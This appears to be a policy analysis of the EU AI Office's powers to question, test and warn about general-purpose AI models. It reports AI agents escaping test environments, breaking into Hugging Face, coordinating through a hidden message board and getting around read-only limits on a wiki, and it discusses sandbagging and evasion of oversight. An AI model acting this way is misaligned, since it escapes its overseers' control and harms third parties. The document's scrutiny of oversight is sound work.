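The Office could continue its dialogues with companies and also send every provider of a systemic-risk model a formal request with the same short list of factual questions every few months. The strongest objection is that companies might become more guarded in conversation if they expected formal questions to follow. Narrow questions would reduce that risk, because a company can list its containment breaches without revealing its research plans. The threat of a fine is also most useful for facts of this kind, which a company knows and might prefer not to disclose.

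Fines and proceedings are less suited to routine use than dialogue because they take much longer and give companies good reason to say as little as possible. But dialogue cannot settle whether the duties to assess risks and report incidents apply to tests of unreleased models. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic could lead to a court ruling on that question, and every provider would then know what it had to tell the Office about any future escape.

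## Can the AI Office test a model itself?

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a general-purpose model itself or have outside experts do it, and the Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Office needs a specific purpose for each evaluation and must consult the AI Board first. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public sign that it has carried one out.

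### Two grounds for an evaluation

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate EU-level systemic risks from a systemic-risk model, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

An evaluation of compliance comes late, because the Office must first gather information and find it insufficient. Suppose a provider reports that its model failed every test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but the records show that it had only ten minutes and no hacking tools. The Office could not tell from these documents what the model could do with more time and hacking tools, so it would have grounds to run its own test.

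The Office can start an investigation of systemic risk sooner, because it does not have to request information first or wait for an alert. An incident report or a worrying research paper could prompt one. But the Office can use this ground only for systemic-risk models, while the panel can send an alert about any general-purpose model. If the panel warned that a small, downloadable model could attack hospital software, the Commission would have to designate it as a systemic-risk model before the Office could investigate it on this ground. In the meantime, the Office's staff could presumably download the model and try it, as anyone else can.

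Neither ground requires providers to submit their models for testing at regular intervals or before release. In each request for access, the Office must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before making a request, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards. The Board cannot veto an evaluation, but Article 92 sets no deadline for consulting it.

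Suppose a provider has three weeks to answer an information request, and the Office needs two weeks to study the reply. Consulting the Board then takes a week, the provider has two weeks to arrange access, and the tests take five weeks. The results would arrive after 13 weeks, or after eight if the Office investigates systemic risk directly without first requesting information, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

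If the Office read the second ground broadly, it could test every new frontier model at release. Any systemic-risk model may pose systemic risks by definition, and Article 92 does not expressly require evidence of a particular danger. Providers would object that the Act lets authorities request only the data they strictly need. That objection is not decisive, because testing can be the only way to find out whether a new model is dangerous. The greater obstacle is that the Office would need many more evaluators.

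### What access can the Commission demand?

Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission listed the types of access this can include in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The regulation does not define them, so the uses in the table are illustrations.

| Type of access | What an evaluator could do with it |
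|---|---|
| Programming interface | Send prompts and score the answers, as a customer could |
| Internal access | Test versions and tools that only employees can use |
| Source code | Check how the software around the model works, including its filters |
| Weights | Retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal calculations |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the model runs and how well the company protects it |
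| System state, to inspect and modify | Change an agent's memory or surroundings in the middle of a task and see how it reacts |

Access can extend to every level the provider grants its own employees, and may go further. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could technically comply while limiting evaluators to a few prompts a minute, even though testing an agent may take thousands of runs. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as other breaches.

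Deep access matters most when a model might hide what it can do. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, gives the example of METR's preliminary test of OpenAI's model o3 in 2025. METR warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Evaluators who have a model's weights can briefly train it on a dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to conceal an ability it already has.

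The Commission's power to demand access to a model that the company has never released is less certain, because it depends on the disputed exemption for research and testing. The implementing regulation mentions "internal access", but this does not settle the question, because an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

#### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable logs of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts might train the model to pass those tests, or work out what the Commission suspected.

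But companies also use logs to detect intruders. If someone stole an evaluator's password and copied the model's weights, the provider might not notice the theft without logs. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own logs, or by letting the provider record who connects but not what they ask.

#### Data in near real time

Article 14(4) of the regulation covers information that a provider shares in or near real time. The Commission decides how the data is sent and for how long, and may first invite the provider to suggest other methods. For example, a provider could report how many requests for help with cyberattacks its filters blocked each hour. The Office would then see a sudden rise much sooner than if it waited for the next six-monthly model report.

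This is the closest the rules come to continuous monitoring, but Article 14(4) governs only how information is sent, so the Commission still needs a power in the Act itself to demand the data. Article 91 covers information necessary to assess compliance, and a court might doubt that a permanent feed is necessary. A feed for a few weeks after a serious incident would be easier to defend.

### Choosing outside experts

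The Commission can find experts through an open call or ordinary public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It can also use an open call to build a standing list and choose experts from it without a further selection procedure, which could save weeks in an emergency.

When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for it before. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and remain independent throughout their appointment.

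A provider can submit concerns about an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This high standard stops companies from delaying an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another. It also means that a provider with a reasonable but unproven suspicion, such as one about an expert's ties to a competitor, must rely on the Commission to investigate.

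### What did the consultation change?

The Commission published a draft of the regulation for comment in March 2026. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, considered the access powers disproportionate (*Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which wants to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supported these powers and asked for stricter rules on experts. The Commission kept the powers and gave providers more chances to comment.

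| Proposal | Made by | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer programming interfaces, with deeper access as a last resort | CCIA Europe | Not adopted, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
| Remove the power to switch off logs | CCIA Europe | Not adopted |
| Drop near-real-time data sharing, or consult the provider on methods | CCIA Europe | The Commission *may* invite the provider's suggestions |
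| Let providers object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| Stop direct appointments from the Scientific Panel | CCIA Europe | Not adopted |
| Make experts declare their interests | Future of Life Institute | Adopted |
| Dismiss experts who lose their independence | Future of Life Institute | The Commission *may* dismiss them |
| Ban experts from joining a provider for 12 months afterwards | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |
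| Give access to versions without safeguards | Future of Life Institute | Not stated, though employee-level access could include them |
| Publish summaries of the findings | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |

Providers did gain time in a related procedure. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the draft gave them at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The final text gives them at least 21 days. CCIA Europe had wanted at least four weeks.

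CCIA Europe's concern about security is reasonable, because weights and source code are among a company's most valuable secrets, and every additional person or computer with access to them could leak them. But if the Commission had to try an interface first, it would lose weeks in cases where an interface is known to be inadequate, such as when a model may be sandbagging. It would be better to let the objective of the evaluation determine the access, provided that the Commission explains its choice in each decision.

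The association's objection to using panel members is weaker. It argued that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. A member who had pressed for an alert could still have a conflict of interest when testing the model to decide whether the alert was right, but the Commission can avoid this by choosing another member.

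Uuk compared the draft with other EU bodies' rules on independence. The European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare five years of interests. Uuk accepted that an immediate ban of this kind would leave too few people who know how to test frontier models, and proposed a transition in which experts could come straight from AI companies until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert.

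The proposal suits a young field, and it's a pity the Commission did not adopt the second stage. As the rules stand, an expert could write a favourable report on a company's model and take a job there the following month. The report might still be right, but the Commission would find it hard to rely on in court.

### Staff and money

Over 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff work in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, citing a written answer from Virkkunen to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. The unit's staff also have to read model reports, follow up incidents and check the answers to information requests, so only some of them could work on an evaluation at any one time.

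Reports conflict on when more staff will arrive. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) wrote that the Office was adding 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies as enforcement started. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to open during 2027. These are probably the same posts. Politis' version is more plausible because it gives the current headcount and describes the job advertisements. If it is right, the Office began enforcement without the extra staff.

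The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, who does not explain how the figure was calculated. Filling all 40 new posts would bring the two units to about 111 staff, 49 short of that target, and the compliance unit also does other work. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the target or publicly responded to it. When Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules, Virkkunen pointed to the existing staff and to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

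Past recruitment suggests that 160 would be hard to reach even with the money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the whole Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. Virkkunen's figure of just over 140 in 2026 implies that the Office missed the target or lost staff. It did attract some specialists, including one from Google and another from the UK's AI Security Institute.

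The post of Lead Scientific Adviser took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, more than a year and a half before Abate's appointment. Abate is a computer scientist at Oxford who works on methods for verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems. According to the European Commission, the adviser's duties include supporting model testing and evaluation, as well as innovation and the adoption of AI.

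The Commission makes up for some of the shortage by hiring specialists, such as METR, who can supply tests that the Office would otherwise have to develop. Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* described a €9 million project on safety, security and fundamental rights, funded by the Digital Europe Programme. This appears to be the Commission's 2025 tender for technical assistance on AI safety. A contractor that designs tests for the Office can get access to a provider's weights only if the Commission appoints it as an independent expert for a particular evaluation.

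The Commission can also draw on its own Joint Research Centre, whose collection of studies on the compute threshold included a method for combining benchmark scores. This work helps the Office decide which models count as highly capable. To find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, the Office needs realistic computer systems for the model to attack, people who can judge the results and enough time to repeat the tests.

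### What could the EU see of Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They were to use it to secure their software. The AI Office had no compulsory powers at the time, so the EU depended heavily on the company's goodwill.

Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, alongside Virkkunen's answer to a question from Müller. Müller had asked about the AI Office's capacity because of the revelations about Mythos. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the Office, so its findings could have reached the Office's staff. But Pisonero Hernández reported only an offer, and no test of Mythos by the Office itself. Virkkunen also said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the powers took effect in August.

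ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could use Mythos to find flaws in European software before criminals did. Evaluating systemic risk is a different task, because an evaluator would also want to know how the model behaves without its safeguards and whether it tries to evade oversight. When access is voluntary, the company decides which of these questions outsiders can investigate.

The episode caused alarm in the European Parliament. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reported a debate on 19 May in which the main political groups warned about depending on foreign companies for models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and called for investment in European alternatives. Developing new European models would take years, however, and would not help the EU find out what the American ones could do.

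With its present powers, the Office could have investigated Mythos for systemic risk without an invitation. Anthropic might have argued that a model available only to selected organisations was not yet on the EU market. That argument would have been weak if any of those organisations were in the EU, because the Commission counts access through an interface as placing a model on the market.

### Why is there no known evaluation?

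The Office's first formal step was to ask questions, and in early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about their models' escapes. It cannot use the first ground for an evaluation until it finds those answers insufficient. The Commission may have begun an evaluation confidentially, since neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires it to announce one.

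The second ground has been available since 2 August, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a good reason to use it. The Office may have judged that it could learn more from OpenAI's records than from a new test. The records show what the models did, and a test lasting a few weeks might not reproduce months of coordination between many agents. But records cannot show whether OpenAI's later changes worked. To check that, evaluators could place GPT-5.6 Sol in a closed environment with a deliberate weakness and see whether it still tried to escape, which would give the Office evidence that did not come from the company.

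### Evaluators inside the companies

Providers currently arrange most independent testing. Under the Code of Practice, outside evaluators help to assess systemic risks, often before release, when the Office has no routine role. The quality of these evaluators therefore affects what the Office learns. At a workshop in July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the proposal was well received, though participants raised some concerns. The scores are meant for evaluators that providers use, not for the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92.

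The Office is now considering a more ambitious arrangement called "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the European Commission invites experts to an online workshop on these evaluations in January 2027. Participants will discuss whether evaluators should also see training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether their access should be continuous.

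*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Article 92 would be a doubtful legal basis for this, because it gives the Commission access for a particular evaluation, not a permanent presence in a laboratory. If the companies did not consent, the EU would probably have to amend the Act.

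Embedded evaluators could notice problems that no test was designed to find. At OpenAI, an evaluator with access to the company's internal systems might have come across the models' message board before it caused an outage, or might equally have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did for two months. Evaluators who stay for months may also come to share the company's assumptions, so the European Commission suggests discussing whether to rotate them.

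Martino Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because providers still decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Code already covers part of this, since signatories must justify to the Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. But a company could give a sound justification based on three weeks of tests without mentioning that its engineers had asked for six. An embedded evaluator would probably know about that request.

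It is still undecided what the evaluator could do with the knowledge. In its call, the Commission asks what embedded evaluators should be free to publish, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay their reports. Its non-exhaustive list of questions does not include when evaluators should go directly to the AI Office.

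## Whom must the AI Office warn?

No provision requires the AI Office to warn the public or any government of a danger it finds in a general-purpose model. The Office must tell the AI Board when it acts on a qualified alert, and it must answer certain requests from national authorities. Otherwise, it can choose whether to warn anyone. In 2026, the Commission commented on each known incident only after a company or outside researchers had made it public.

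### What the Office has to pass on

The European Commission's January 2024 decision establishing the AI Office tasks it with "monitoring the emergence of unforeseen risks" from general-purpose models, "including by responding to alerts from the scientific panel". The word "including" implies that the Office should also look for risks on its own. But the decision doesn't define a response, so anything from closing an alert to recalling a model would count.

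Under the decision, the Office is also to support other Commission departments and "raise awareness about emerging risks". This task appears in an article on cooperation within the Commission, so the intended audience is probably other Commission officials. Officials responsible for health or energy could then warn hospitals or grid operators, but the decision does not require them to.

| Recipient | What the Office passes on | Is it a duty? |
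|---|---|---|
| AI Board | News of a qualified alert, before the Commission uses its powers in response | Yes |
| AI Board | Measures under Articles 91 to 94, such as a request for information | Yes |
| National authority investigating a high-risk AI system | Relevant information, within 30 days | Yes, on request |
| Other Commission departments | Awareness of emerging risks | Yes, in general terms |
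| Regulators outside the EU | Confidential information, under a confidentiality arrangement | No |
| Company at risk | A warning | No |
| The public | A warning | No |

The first two duties come from Article 90(2), in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. It is unclear whether the second applies only after an alert, because it appears in a paragraph about alerts but covers "any measure". On the broader reading, the Board should arguably have been told about the information requests of August 2026. Article 90 does not specify how much the Office must tell the Board, and it does not require the Board's members to warn anyone in their own countries.

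Both duties apply only if the Office decides to act. Suppose a provider reports that criminals used its model to disable a port's control systems, and the Office takes no measure because it is satisfied with the provider's response. Article 90 would not require the Office to tell the Board, even though the criminals might attack a port in another country next. The provider must inform national authorities only "as appropriate", which might mean only those in the country where the attack took place.

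National authorities can get more information by asking. Under *Article 75*, as worded before the AI Omnibus, the Office must answer a request with any information it considers relevant to whether a high-risk AI system breaks the rules. This helps an authority that already suspects a particular system, but it will matter little before December 2027, when the first of the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

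### What confidentiality allows

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* sets out the confidentiality rules for everyone involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, legal proceedings and national security. But the fourth paragraph provides that these rules do not affect the Commission's or member states' rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings". The Commission therefore cannot treat Article 78 as a ban on warning people. The paragraph doesn't create a duty to warn either, because it only preserves rights and obligations that exist elsewhere.

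The Office would not have to reveal a model's source code or weights to tell the public that the model helps users break into computer networks. The provider might object that its safety failure is confidential business information. In competition cases, the EU courts have protected such information only if few people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection. A company's interest in hiding its model's escape from a test environment would probably fail the last condition.

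The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out the procedure the Commission must follow to publish information from formal proceedings that a company claims is confidential. The Commission can disclose the information if there is an "overriding interest" in doing so, but the company has a week to object. If it objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week. The company can therefore delay publication by about two weeks, which is longer than the roughly four days that the break-in at Hugging Face lasted. In an emergency, the Commission would do better to leave out the disputed details and warn people at once.

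**Other governments.** Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality. This may exclude some useful partners, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but doesn't regulate them. Christoph described an international network on AI measurement and evaluation whose members include the EU, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network is developing shared evaluation methods, which would help governments understand each other's warnings, but it does not oblige them to send any.

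The Act has no specific procedure for warning a potential victim. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not know whose agent had attacked it. If OpenAI had already told the Office, the Office could have told Hugging Face without revealing any trade secret, but it would have had no duty to do so. It would be harder to warn the companies that use a dangerous model, because usually only the provider has the customer list.

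Members of the Scientific Panel have less freedom to warn people than the Commission does. The European Commission's regulation on the panel requires them to sign a declaration of confidentiality and allows the Commission to dismiss them for revealing confidential information from their work. Article 78's exception for warnings covers the Commission, member states, their authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems, but it doesn't mention panel members. A biologist on the panel could publish a warning about a danger she had discovered in her own laboratory, but not about one she had read about in a provider's documents.

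Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 creates a structural imbalance in practice and proposed giving regulators access to information under confidential but enforceable terms. The blog quotes a safeguard that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words are not in the adopted text of Article 78. The proposal could help the Office learn more, but the Office could not easily share the additional information.

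### Does a qualified alert have to be public?

Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations "without undue delay", unless this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". Article 12 does not mention alerts.

The duty can reasonably be read to include alerts. It covers opinions that the panel gives while carrying out its tasks under Article 68 of the Act, and the European Commission (2025) listed alerting the Office among those tasks when it invited experts to apply. An alert also has to explain why the panel suspects a danger, which makes it an opinion in the ordinary sense.

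The rest of the regulation suggests the opposite. It covers alerts in a separate chapter and requires the Office to provide a secure interface for sending them. The article on hearings refers to the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) "and 90", as if alerts were additional to those under Article 68(3). On balance, the secretariat probably does not have to publish an alert. Even if it had to, the exceptions would often cover the most important parts, though it could still publish a redacted version.

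Publishing an alert immediately could also do harm. If the panel warned that a free, downloadable model could break into hospital software, attackers would learn which model to download before the hospitals had repaired the flaw. It would be safer to publish a summary once the Office has dealt with the alert and the people at risk have had time to respond. The panel could propose this in its rules of procedure, which need the secretariat's agreement. In the meantime, a journalist could request an alert under the EU's general law on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests.

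### Substitutes for a warning

An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model can prevent harm even if nobody receives a warning. But it cannot affect copies people have already downloaded, so potential victims still need to know what those copies can do. Article 93 does not require the Commission to announce such an order.

The Commission could also make the provider give the warning. Article 53 requires providers to keep the companies that build on their models informed of the models' capabilities and limits. If a provider concealed a newly discovered weakness from those companies, the Commission could order it to comply without first evaluating the model. But the warning would go only to the provider's customers, so it would not have helped Hugging Face as the victim of an attack.

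Formal proceedings can serve as a public signal. Christoph noted that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously after the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, other laboratories will learn which practices it considers suspect. However, these signals would concern conduct the Commission had already investigated, and might come months after it discovered the danger.

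The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, gave a general warning that people could misuse AI to find vulnerabilities and automate cyberattacks. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen (2026) said that advanced AI can create the means to exploit a flaw in minutes or hours. A major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while an attacker using AI needs only computing power.

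The plan also includes practical help. Virkkunen promised a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026 and a campaign to help maintainers of important open-source software fix its most serious flaws. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association for makers of outdoor equipment, told its members in *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ENISA would issue guidance on AI-powered threats from the third quarter of the year. Word of the plan therefore reached businesses far from the AI industry.

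The plan appeared nine days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, which makes it the closest the Commission came to an advance warning in 2026. But Virkkunen spoke of malicious people misusing AI, not of models escaping from their developers' tests. Better security could protect a company against both, but the plan gave Hugging Face no reason to expect an attack from OpenAI. The law firm REVERA's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan* (2026) also notes that the plan creates no new obligations, so the Office has no more duty to issue specific warnings than it had before.

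### Who spoke first in 2026?

| Incident | Who made it public | Earliest known comment by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 31 July |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Anthropic, by 31 July | 31 July |
| German wiki | Reuters on 4 September, after outside researchers found the posts | 7 September |
| RubyGems | Independent researchers on 11 September | By 18 September |

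The Commission can fairly defend its silence in July, because it had no enforcement powers yet and Hugging Face had already contained the attack. Its silence about the wiki is harder to judge. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but Euractiv later contradicted this. If the report existed and arrived before 4 September, the Commission knew about the takeover and did not disclose it, which the law allowed.

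Regnier's statement of 7 September also contained little that a potential victim could use. He said the Commission took the matter very seriously, was monitoring it closely and was in contact with OpenAI. According to The Brussels Times, the agents were allowed to read the site but not to post on it, and they found a way around the restriction. Other website operators would have benefited from knowing how the agents did this and how to detect them.

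The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that the Office knew of the RubyGems incident, but it did so only after the researchers had published their account. Virkkunen spoke publicly later still, in October. Constantin reported that in Dublin she described the subjects of the Office's information requests without naming any companies.

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen issued a much broader warning on 16 September. In her annual State of the Union address, she called for pacing the development of frontier models because they could be so disruptive (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries. That cooperation could produce the confidentiality arrangements the Commission needs before it can share secrets with those countries' regulators.

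Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to von der Leyen's call for slower AI development. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. Her speech may have raised the political priority of AI safety, but a hospital or software company could not tell from it which danger to prepare for.

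In November, two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement, Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It recommends continuous monitoring, incident reporting, independent evaluations, and learning from failures and near misses. Its abstract does not propose a duty to warn. But companies can learn from each other's near misses only if they hear about them, and competitors have little reason to tell each other.

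### Should the Office have a duty to warn?

The main argument for a duty to warn is that the Office may be the only body that both knows about a danger and has no commercial reason to hide it. If two providers separately reported that their agents had switched off safety limits at water companies, neither provider would see the pattern, but the Office could see it and alert every national water authority.

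A legal duty to warn would also make silence harder to justify. Officials with a choice can find reasons to wait, such as an unfinished investigation or the risk of a trade dispute. A provider may sue the Commission for damages over a mistaken warning, while potential victims may never learn that officials withheld one. The duty would give officials a defence if a careful warning proved wrong.

EU law already contains duties to warn in other fields. Under the general food law of 2002, public authorities must take appropriate steps to inform the public if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a food is a risk to health. Under NIS2, the cybersecurity law, national authorities must, where appropriate, inform other member states affected by a significant incident, but they may choose whether to tell the public.

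False alarms are a serious objection to a duty to warn. Suppose the Office examines 100 suspected dangers a year, of which five are real. If it recognises four of the five but also mistakes 10% of the harmless cases for dangers, it will issue about 14 warnings, ten of them false, and people might soon stop listening. If a stricter standard cut the error rate for harmless cases to 2% but identified only three of the real dangers, the Office would issue about five warnings, two of them false, and would miss two real dangers instead of one. These figures are invented, but any duty to warn would require a similar choice between false alarms and missed dangers.

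Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because people can usually protect themselves without knowing how a model works inside. The risk of helping attackers is more serious. Security researchers often deal with this risk by telling a software maker about a flaw first and publishing the details after the maker has had time to fix it. The Office could likewise start by warning the companies and governments that can fix a problem. This would work less well if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, because secrecy would then mainly keep the victims uninformed.

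The most difficult objection is that providers might tell the Office less. The Office learns much from voluntary dialogue, and a company may not mention a worrying test result if the Office would have to publish it. A legal duty to report does not fully solve this, because many near misses fall outside it. The Office could reduce the problem by describing the danger without naming the provider, but there are so few leading developers that others might guess which one it meant.

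A limited duty would answer most of these objections. If the Office had credible evidence of an imminent and serious danger, it would have to inform national authorities and any identifiable victims without delay. It could decide separately whether to warn the public, and would have to record its reasons if it chose not to. National governments already handle classified information and could warn their own hospitals or power companies discreetly. The Office would still have to judge what counts as credible evidence, so the law should let it send a warning marked as uncertain before it finishes investigating.
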